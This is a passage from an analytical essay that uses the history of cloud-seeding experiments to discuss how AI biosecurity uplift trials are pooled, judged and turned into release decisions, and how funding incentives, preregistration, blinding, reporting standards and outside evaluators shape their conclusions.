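To combine them, researchers need a model of how uplift changes. The simplest is a straight line:

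log risk ratio = a + b × release date.

Suppose researchers run five trials half a year apart, each as precise as Active Site's.

| What they estimate | Standard error (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Average uplift over the five trials | 0.27 |
| Uplift from the latest model, using the line | 0.47 |
| Uplift from the latest model, using only its own trial | 0.61 |
| Uplift from the next model, half a year later, using the line | 0.64 |

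The average is the most precise estimate, but it describes a model that is a year out of date. Four earlier trials only modestly improve the estimate for the latest model. Predicting the next model's uplift from the line is less precise than testing that model in one new trial, even if uplift follows a straight line. A sudden jump in capability would make the prediction worse.

There is little agreement on how fast uplift will change. Rodriguez and colleagues think the better advice from 2026 models could increase it, but the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more cautious. After seeing the trial's results, they gave a median forecast that 7% of an AI arm would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Vaccaro and colleagues' average of 0.53 is close to the 0.64 they found in 2024, when most of the studies used older, non-generative AI. The tasks and participants also changed,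 so the similar averages don't show that AI has stopped becoming more useful.

A platform trial suits this situation better than a series of separate trials. Researchers keep one laboratory, one protocol and one internet arm running, and add or drop models as companies release new ones. The METR post suggests a similar "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. As in any trial with several waves, researchers still need to compare each model's users with people who were in the internet arm at the same time.

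The post's main proposal is to run trials twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide to laboratory results. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release. The author sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, because the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. His proposal excludes open-weight models because it covers only releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it hosts.

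### Silverman's stricter test

Pooling studies should be easier in cloud seeding, where the treatment is stable. The meteorologist Bernard Silverman nevertheless judged each experiment separately when he reviewed the field in the early 2000s. In his 2001 review of attempts to freeze the water in convective clouds, the kind that produce showers, he found that favorable results had come from exploratory analyses that nobody had later confirmed.

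In *A Critical Assessment of Hygroscopic Seeding of Convective Clouds for Rainfall Enhancement* (2003), Silverman then examined four randomized experiments with salt particles, which attract water and help drops grow. He gave weight only to analyses specified in the original design, and applied a Bonferroni correction if there were several.

| Experiment | Sample | Change in rain | p-value | Threshold | Silverman's verdict |
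|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 127 storms | +116%, 40 to 50 minutes after selection | 0.006 | 0.01 | Significant |
| Mexico | 99 storms | +58% in the first hour | 0.058 | Very strict, because of many planned tests | Failed to replicate South Africa |
| Thailand | 67 groups of clouds | +109% over their lifetime | 0.02 | 0.025 | Significant |
| India | 160 days | +24% in 24 hours | 0.04 | 0.05 | Significant |

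The verdict on the Mexican experiment looks harsh. The experimenters copied the South African procedures and even used pilots who had flown there, but they planned so many tests that hardly any result could have passed. Silverman wrote that the Mexican result would have been significant if the design had specified the South African hypotheses. His own figures support this only after adjusting for the rain that fell before treatment. Without the adjustment, the lowest p-value across the five time periods was 0.038, above the 0.01 needed for significance.

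A meta-analysis would combine the estimates from the two experiments. With the same adjustment, rain in the first hour was 41% higher on seeded storms in South Africa and 43% higher in Mexico. A rough fixed-effect average, using standard errors inferred from the p-values, is 42%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 80%. Silverman considered these adjusted figures exploratory, so the interval is probably too narrow. But two experiments on different continents produced almost the same estimate, which is better evidence than "failed to replicate" suggests.

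Silverman also required a physical explanation, and he had stronger doubts about that. The salt was supposed to make rain start sooner, but most of the apparent increase in rain came too late for that to explain it. In Thailand, rain was only 10% higher in the 30 minutes after treatment (p = 0.44). He concluded that seeding with salt was not scientifically proven, despite three significant results. Pooling the studies can't supply the missing explanation.

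Under Silverman's rules, Active Site's post hoc estimate, that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, would count for very little. Those rules are a reasonable standard for a scientific claim, but Silverman didn't think people should stop seeding until someone had met it. He continued to advocate seeding where appropriate, with an independent evaluation of every project.

### From an estimate to a decision

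Whether something is proven is a separate question from whether to act on it, though people often confuse the two. In a 2003 report, the US National Research Council found no convincing scientific proof that weather modification works. A review panel (Boe, Bomar and colleagues, 2004) responded through the weather modification community's journal, calling the report very disappointing because it gave so little support to operational seeding. But a water agency can accept that seeding is unproven and still decide that it is worth the money.

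Myron Tribus, an assistant secretary of commerce, had already made this argument in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* (1970). He complained that experimenters flew about half their missions without seeding, just to randomize, whatever the expense. He preferred decision analysis, which weighs the probability of each outcome against its costs. He also thought that a few detailed observations could be worth more than many rainfall totals. If someone burns a company's logo into a cloud at a place and time announced in advance, nobody needs a large sample to be convinced. The zigzag lines of snow over Idaho were evidence of this kind. But Tribus also praised the Colorado State seeding research as a classic experiment, and that group later withdrew its Climax results, so understanding the physics didn't protect him from a false positive.

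Decision analysis requires a probability, which depends partly on what people believed beforehand. A Bayesian update can treat those beliefs as one more study in the pooling formula. Before Active Site's results, the median forecasts implied a risk ratio of 2.25. Suppose a forecaster was 95% sure the ratio was between 1 and 5. Combining that belief with the trial's 0.79 gives a ratio of 1.6 (0.8 to 3.2). The forecaster's probability that AI at least doubles the success rate falls from 61% to 27%. For an equally confident skeptic who started from a ratio of 1, the probability falls from 5% to 1%.

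Suppose a doubling counts as dangerous uplift and would cause 20 units of harm. Suppose also that safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 80% of that harm.

| Choice | Loss if uplift is dangerous | Loss if it isn't | Expected loss at 27% | Expected loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 5 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.04 |
| Ignore the estimate | 20 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

The forecaster should add safeguards and the skeptic shouldn't, although both have seen the same trial. Safeguards are worth adding when

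probability of dangerous uplift > cost of safeguards / (harm × share of harm prevented),

which here is 1/(20 × 0.8), or about 6%. Statistical significance doesn't come into it. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 20, the threshold falls to about 0.1% and the skeptic should act as well. If safeguards prevent only 5% of the harm, because attackers switch to another model, even certainty that uplift is dangerous wouldn't justify the cost at 20 units of harm.

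Parry and colleagues asked people for the chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned Active Site's results. If a repeat of the study found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would be 0.7%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the original. An increase of that size in the chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $4 billion. A $1.9 million trial would pay for itself if it had even a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to safeguards that prevented that increase. These forecasts are guesses about rare events, but trials would look like a bad investment only if the forecasts were far too high.

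### Cheap action and costly restrictions

Many cloud seeders have acted on weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose seeding costs a water agency $1 million a winter and each 1% of extra precipitation is worth $500,000. Seeding pays if the expected gain is above 2%, even if no experiment can distinguish that gain from zero. Columbia News Service's *Cloud Seeding Bears Fruit in China, but Remains a Globally Controversial Practice* reports that the US had 34 projects in 2024 and that China spent $2 billion between 2014 and 2021. After the Israel 4 experiment, Israel made the same kind of calculation and stopped seeding.

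For an AI company, adding a safeguard is like running a cheap seeding program. Releasing a model is more like seeding a hurricane, because a mistake could hurt people who had no say in it. Klima (2011) recounts a 1972 decision analysis by Howard and colleagues, who weighed the possible property damage against the chance that seeding would weaken a storm. They concluded that seeding would place a "great responsibility" on policymakers. A government that seeds a hurricane may be liable for the damage that follows, whereas nobody is to blame for a natural hurricane.

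The case for precaution is that the harm could be enormous and irreversible, while companies can loosen a safeguard later. Proof that safeguards are needed may also arrive too late. The METR post points out that they take months to build and advises companies to have them working before a trial provides that proof. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals.

The argument against restrictions without proof is that they also harm people. A safeguard that blocks legitimate questions slows medical research, including work on vaccines and treatments. No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, so if lifting a restriction required proof of safety beyond doubt, no restriction would ever end. Restrictions may also achieve little if an equally capable open model is available.

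These objections are much stronger against some measures than others. A modest probability of danger is enough to justify a narrow filter that a company can adjust within days. Withholding a model from all biologists is far more burdensome and needs better evidence, a date for reviewing the decision, and a stated result that would reverse it. A developer can't reverse the release of open weights, so it should have that evidence before releasing them.

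## How institutions and incentives shape conclusions

A company deciding whether to release a model usually relies on studies that it ran or paid for. Cloud seeders, their customers and the agencies that funded them also judged work in which they had a stake. Their record shows how a stake can influence a conclusion even when nobody falsifies data.

### Operators and their customers

By 1977 the United States had 88 commercial seeding projects, which covered about 7% of the country. Hsu, Gabriel and Changnon write in *Statistical Techniques and Key Issues for the Evaluation of Operational Weather Modification* that such projects generally started from the premise that seeding works and needs no proof.

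Most cloud seeding money still comes from states and local bodies. In 2023, Utah approved $12 million in one-time funding and $5 million a year, according to GAO. Some contracts require no independent evaluation and count only inputs, such as the number of seeding operations. Operators who evaluate their own work may have a contract extension at stake. A researcher told GAO that some of them may report only positive results to justify their programs to sponsors.

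Reporting only good years can make seeding appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose seeding has no effect, and each winter's estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Half of the winters will show a gain by chance, and those gains will average 8%. A review that GAO cites found that articles often quote gains of 5% to 15% and rarely mention the uncertainty. Those figures may have a better basis than selective reporting, but a sponsor who sees only the good winters can't tell.

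The timing of seeding programs can also exaggerate the benefit. Customers often hire seeders after several dry years, and Hsu and colleagues warn against using those years as the baseline. If rainfall was 20% below normal before seeding and then returns to normal on its own, seeding will appear to have increased it by 25%. Some countries also suspend their programs when water becomes plentiful, so the seeded period ends with wet years.

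Cloud seeding programs can continue for decades without clear evidence of whether they work. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that North Dakota's program increased rainfall by an average of 3% between 1977 and 2018. Only two of the study's nine comparisons met its lenient significance threshold of 0.10. If seeding did nothing and the comparisons were independent, two or more would meet that threshold about 23% of the time.

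Rangno, the Colorado forecaster who became a critic of seeding, calls commercial seeding a "win-win situation" because the seeders get paid and the agencies that hire them appear to be doing something about a drought. Politics can also end a program without proof that it failed. A Kansas official told GAO that one program there closed partly because of negative public opinion.

### Agencies that needed seeding to work

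Eminent scientists from other fields helped persuade the US government that it could control the weather. Harper names Langmuir, the mathematician John von Neumann, the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin and the physicist Edward Teller. All four thought weather control needed only money and laboratory time. Meteorologists, who still struggled to forecast 36 hours ahead, knew that the atmosphere was much harder to control than a laboratory. But their profession had less prestige, and federal leaders dismissed their concerns.

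The Bureau of Reclamation, which supplies water to the western states, became the largest federal sponsor of weather modification. Its budget for this work grew from $0.1 million in 1963 to $9.6 million in 1979, more than half of the federal total, according to Changnon and Lambright's *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy*. By 1966 it was paying for research in all 17 western states. Senators from those states wanted more water and protected the program when the bureau's other budgets fell. Changnon and Lambright sum up the bureau's attitude as "Enough science is resolved to begin applications."

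In June 1968, while the Climax experimenters were still running two follow-up experiments, the bureau awarded Colorado State University and its consultants $468,000 to design the pilot project in the San Juan Mountains. Rangno believes the grant put enormous pressure on the experimenters to confirm their first result, though he also thinks they sincerely believed in that result.

Pressure can lead honest researchers to look harder for some errors than for others. They may recheck the date and measurements of a storm that seems to contradict an expected gain, but they are less likely to recheck a storm that fits. The errors that critics later found in Climax II mostly favored seeding. Selective checking would produce that pattern, but so could chance or an ordinary mistake in procedure.

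According to Rangno, nobody questioned the Climax results at the pilot project's planning conferences. He thinks local weather forecasters could have told the planners that cloud tops did not stay near the level the experimenters had assumed. A National Academy panel endorsed Climax in 1973, before the pilot project had finished. The supporting experiments came from the same university as Climax, so they were not independent replications.

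The U.S. military used cloud seeding in war before anyone knew whether it worked. From 1967 to 1972, it tried to increase rain over Vietnam to slow enemy troops and supplies. After the secret program became public in 1974, a backlash in Congress helped end military research on weather modification.

Agencies can also read too much into a disappointing result. The weather agency NOAA ended almost all of its seeding research in 1982, after the second phase of the Florida experiment failed to confirm the first phase's results. Many people saw the second phase as a negative result, though it was too small to rule out a modest increase in rainfall. NOAA was also facing general budget cuts at the time.

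A two-year assessment of hail research recommended that the government either spend at least $3 million a year for up to 20 years or stop completely, because the existing budget could never produce a meaningful answer. AI companies and their funders face a similar choice when they pay for a series of trials that are each too small to detect a modest effect.

### Official reviews and the seeders' reply

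Governments and scientific bodies reviewed weather modification many times, but their recommendations often had little effect.

| Year | Review | Main conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Advisory Committee on Weather Control | Weather modification was in the national interest | Congress started a research program in 1958 |
| 1964 | National Research Council | Large-scale operations would be premature | Commercial seeding continued |
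| 1973 | National Academy of Sciences panel | Climax had demonstrated an increase in snow | The experimenters withdrew the result in 1979 |
| 1978 | Weather Modification Advisory Board | One agency should lead a larger national program | Congress passed no such law |
| 2003 | National Research Council | No convincing proof that seeding worked | The seeders' association objected |
| 2024 | GAO | Reliable information on effectiveness was lacking | A 2026 review found problems with operators' reports |

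Changnon and Lambright report that outside reviewers repeatedly wanted more basic research and a single agency in charge, usually NOAA. The Bureau of Reclamation often opposed a lead agency to protect its own position, and NOAA never took the role. Changnon and Lambright also cite the 1978 board's statistical task force (David Brillinger, Lyle Jones and John Tukey) on the poor designs that made large field projects inconclusive. They called for a larger federal research program, a recommendation in which Changnon also had an interest because his own group did federally funded work on seeding.

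The Weather Modification Association, which represents seeders and researchers, replied to the National Research Council's 2003 report. In *The Weather Modification Association's Response to the National Research Council's Report*, Boe, Bomar and colleagues (2004) objected that the council had defined proof so strictly that few claims about the atmosphere could meet it. They pointed out that the press had reported the council's finding without mentioning this definition, and argued that human-caused climate change could not be proved by the same standard.

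The climate comparison is weak because several independent kinds of evidence support human-caused warming and, over decades, the effect is large compared with natural variation. But Boe and colleagues were right that "no convincing proof" is easy to mistake for evidence that seeding doesn't work. They also complained that the council's panel included nobody from the seeding industry. Their own panel had the expertise, but it wasn't independent because it consisted of members of the association.

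Boe and colleagues supported new randomized experiments, though they thought most commercial programs could not randomize. They admitted that seeders did many evaluations in-house and recommended independent reviews of the methods. Because these concessions went against the industry's interests, they are more credible than the group's general defense of seeding.

Seeders could fairly say that their customers had to decide whether to pay for seeding before scientists agreed on whether it worked. A water agency has to set a budget every year, so it can't leave the question open indefinitely as a reviewer can. In KUNM's *Snow scientists say cloud seeding has big potential* (2025), GAO's Karen Howard said that officials have to consider the return on their investment, which is difficult when the effectiveness is unclear.

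Critics also had reputations to protect. After the exaggerated claims of the early 1950s, many Weather Bureau leaders concluded that no one could modify the weather, a position that would have been embarrassing to reverse. Rangno and Hobbs won a prize in 2005 for work that included their critiques. Rangno writes that they re-analyzed fewer than six published successes and that none was what the experimenters had claimed. But they chose which experiments to examine, so we can't infer from their findings how often seeding experiments are wrong. Their specific corrections are stronger evidence, because others can check them against the snowfall records.

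### Incentives in AI uplift research

An AI company has reason to welcome a null result, since a finding of uplift could delay a release or require costly safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard for AI evaluations, describes in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. Deadlines also push evaluators toward small, quick trials, which are the most likely to miss a real effect.

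Other incentives favor an alarming result. It can make a model look powerful or support regulations that burden smaller competitors. It may also help safety groups raise money and bring more work to companies that sell tests. People who run trials may also overestimate the need for more of them. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial has proposed two such trials a year, and though the proposal may be sound, he has a stake in it.

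The published results don't consistently favor the studies' funders. The Amazon-led study reported material uplift from the model it tested, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved novices' plans 2.53-fold. Reflection concluded that its model gave no material uplift, although its trial could not measure this. The Active Site trial received money from a biosecurity funder and missed its primary endpoint. These studies differ too much in their tasks and participants to show how funding affected the results, and nobody outside the companies knows how many studies they haven't published.

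The Active Site trial had funders with different interests. Hong and colleagues name Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum. Sentinel Bio funds work on biosecurity, while the forum is an industry body that includes all three companies whose models were tested. Sentinel Bio and the forum each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorized publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at six AI companies for help with the design and operations.

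The paper lists no competing interests. It discloses its funding, but readers have to know what the Frontier Model Forum is to see the connection with the models under test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 set of 33 guidelines, would require studies to state explicitly any support from companies whose products they evaluate, including free access to models.

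The paper's wording doesn't clearly favor either side, since it overstates both the evidence of uplift and the evidence against large uplift. Its discussion says that AI "did improve cell culture performance," which is fair for speed, but the difference in success rates was not significant. The discussion also says that the results exclude average effects above 2.6-fold, but that limit depends on a model chosen after the trial.

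Company reports on new models, often called system cards, can mislead by leaving things out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that many omit basic details of how the company tested the model. Some give results only with safeguards on, so the model looks less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them. Others give no human score for comparison, which can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model's score of 60% on a biology test might be alarming if experts average 30%, but not if students average 80%.

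### How well the remedies work

Registering a study's plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to change the question after seeing the results. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin in 2015 compared large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, since this is a before-and-after comparison, like many weak evaluations of cloud seeding.

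Active Site registered its protocol before participants started, and its analysis plan during the trial but before the researchers knew who was in which arm. Readers can therefore check what changed, including the switch to a different statistical test. But registration offers less protection against a company that hopes to find nothing, because the company can register a trial that is too small and still follow its plan. So the plan should state the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect.

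Outside statisticians help most when they control part of the study. Whitetop had two distinguished statistical advisers, but its field staff kept the envelopes with the random assignments. In a comment on Braham's 1979 article, Frederick Mosteller recalled a conference where statisticians asked to work with physical scientists through every phase of a study instead of only advising. He said a major obstacle was the lack of money for full-time work.

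At Active Site, an independent statistician made the random assignments using numbers that a US standards agency publishes at regular intervals. The researchers had registered in advance which publication times they would use, so anyone can check that nobody chose a draw that suited them. The same procedure would have answered the main accusation against Whitetop. There is little direct evidence that outside statisticians make conclusions more accurate overall, and the Climax group had a statistician of its own.

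**Independent adjudication** is most valuable when the outcome requires judgment. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined medical trials in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others did not. On average, those who knew exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. Graders who can tell which attack plans came from the AI arm could similarly bias their scores toward the result they expect.

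Active Site used two couriers to collect samples and mixed samples from the different arms before testing, so the assessors could not guess a sample's arm from the order. A separate three-person committee decided which participants had attended enough sessions for the secondary analysis, also without knowing participants' arms. One committee member worked at SecureBio, which helped with the study and later published a re-analysis with RAND. Uplift research is a small field, so it will often be easier to hide the assignments from assessors than to find qualified people with no connections to the study.

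**A decision rule agreed in advance** lets outsiders check whether a conclusion follows from the results. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from individual cases. Israel 4's committee, for example, set its significance thresholds before the experiment. Because Amazon published its rule, readers can see that the uplift its researchers described for radiological plans did not by itself meet their criterion.

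*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks companies to state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. Companies should also state what happens if the result is inconclusive, which is the most likely outcome of a small trial. Otherwise, a company can treat such a result as permission to release the model.

Better evidence supports open data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioral sciences in which researchers re-analyzed published data using other reasonable methods. They reached the same general conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. Another study found significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that required authors to share their data and code. Results published in journals that require data sharing are easier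 to reproduce, although more careful researchers may also prefer those journals.

Uplift researchers may have good reasons to withhold attack plans or chat transcripts. They could still publish each participant's assigned group, baseline measurements and scores, after removing anything that might identify them. STREAM recommends giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

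**Reporting standards** make omissions easier to notice, but nobody has yet shown that the two AI standards lead to better decisions. Companies following STREAM describe the test, the exact model, the comparison scores and the uncertainty. They also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether staff disagreed. STREAM mainly covers benchmarks, with preliminary advice on uplift studies in an appendix. Its scores measure the quality of the report rather than the test, so a company could score well by clearly describing a poor test.

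The 33 guidelines cover randomized trials directly, including registration, blinding, data sharing and conflicts of interest. Their developers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them improves research. They expect gradual adoption and advise against following only some of the guidelines, since good reporting can't compensate for too small a sample.

A federal law passed in the early 1970s requires anyone who modifies the weather in the United States, including by cloud seeding, to report it. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) concluded that NOAA, which keeps the records, needs to strengthen its oversight. According to E&E News' *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says*, some operators may submit inconsistent information or no report at all. AI reporting standards could have the same problem if nobody checks what companies submit.

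### Outside testing

Companies run or commission many of the uplift studies they use for release decisions, though some bring in outsiders for part of the work. Anthropic, for example, had Deloitte grade the plans in one of its trials. An outside grader can prevent biased scoring, but the company may still choose the participants, the task and the sample size.

Legal requirements for outside testing are limited. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows internal testing. Companies that sign a voluntary EU code of practice commit to using independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but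 doesn't require them to hire any. None of these rules specifically requires a randomized uplift trial.

States also differ in how much evaluation they require of cloud seeding programs. GAO reports that Colorado requires operators to estimate their effectiveness every year and requires periodic evaluations that use different data and methods. Idaho's annual reports don't have to assess effectiveness. GAO suggests that more states could make evaluation a condition of a license, but warns that the money and expertise may not be available.

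Outside testing is much less useful if a company can choose which results to publish. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluator's test. A company that hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favorable report has a 49% chance of getting a pass, if their errors are independent. A safety group could make the opposite mistake by running three trials of a harmless model and publishing only the most alarming result. If each trial has a 5% false positive rate, the group has a 14% chance of getting at least one false alarm. A public register of commissioned tests would expose both practices.

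Who chooses and pays evaluators can also affect what they report. In a randomized experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, factories chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a government institute could assign the evaluators and repeat some of their tests.
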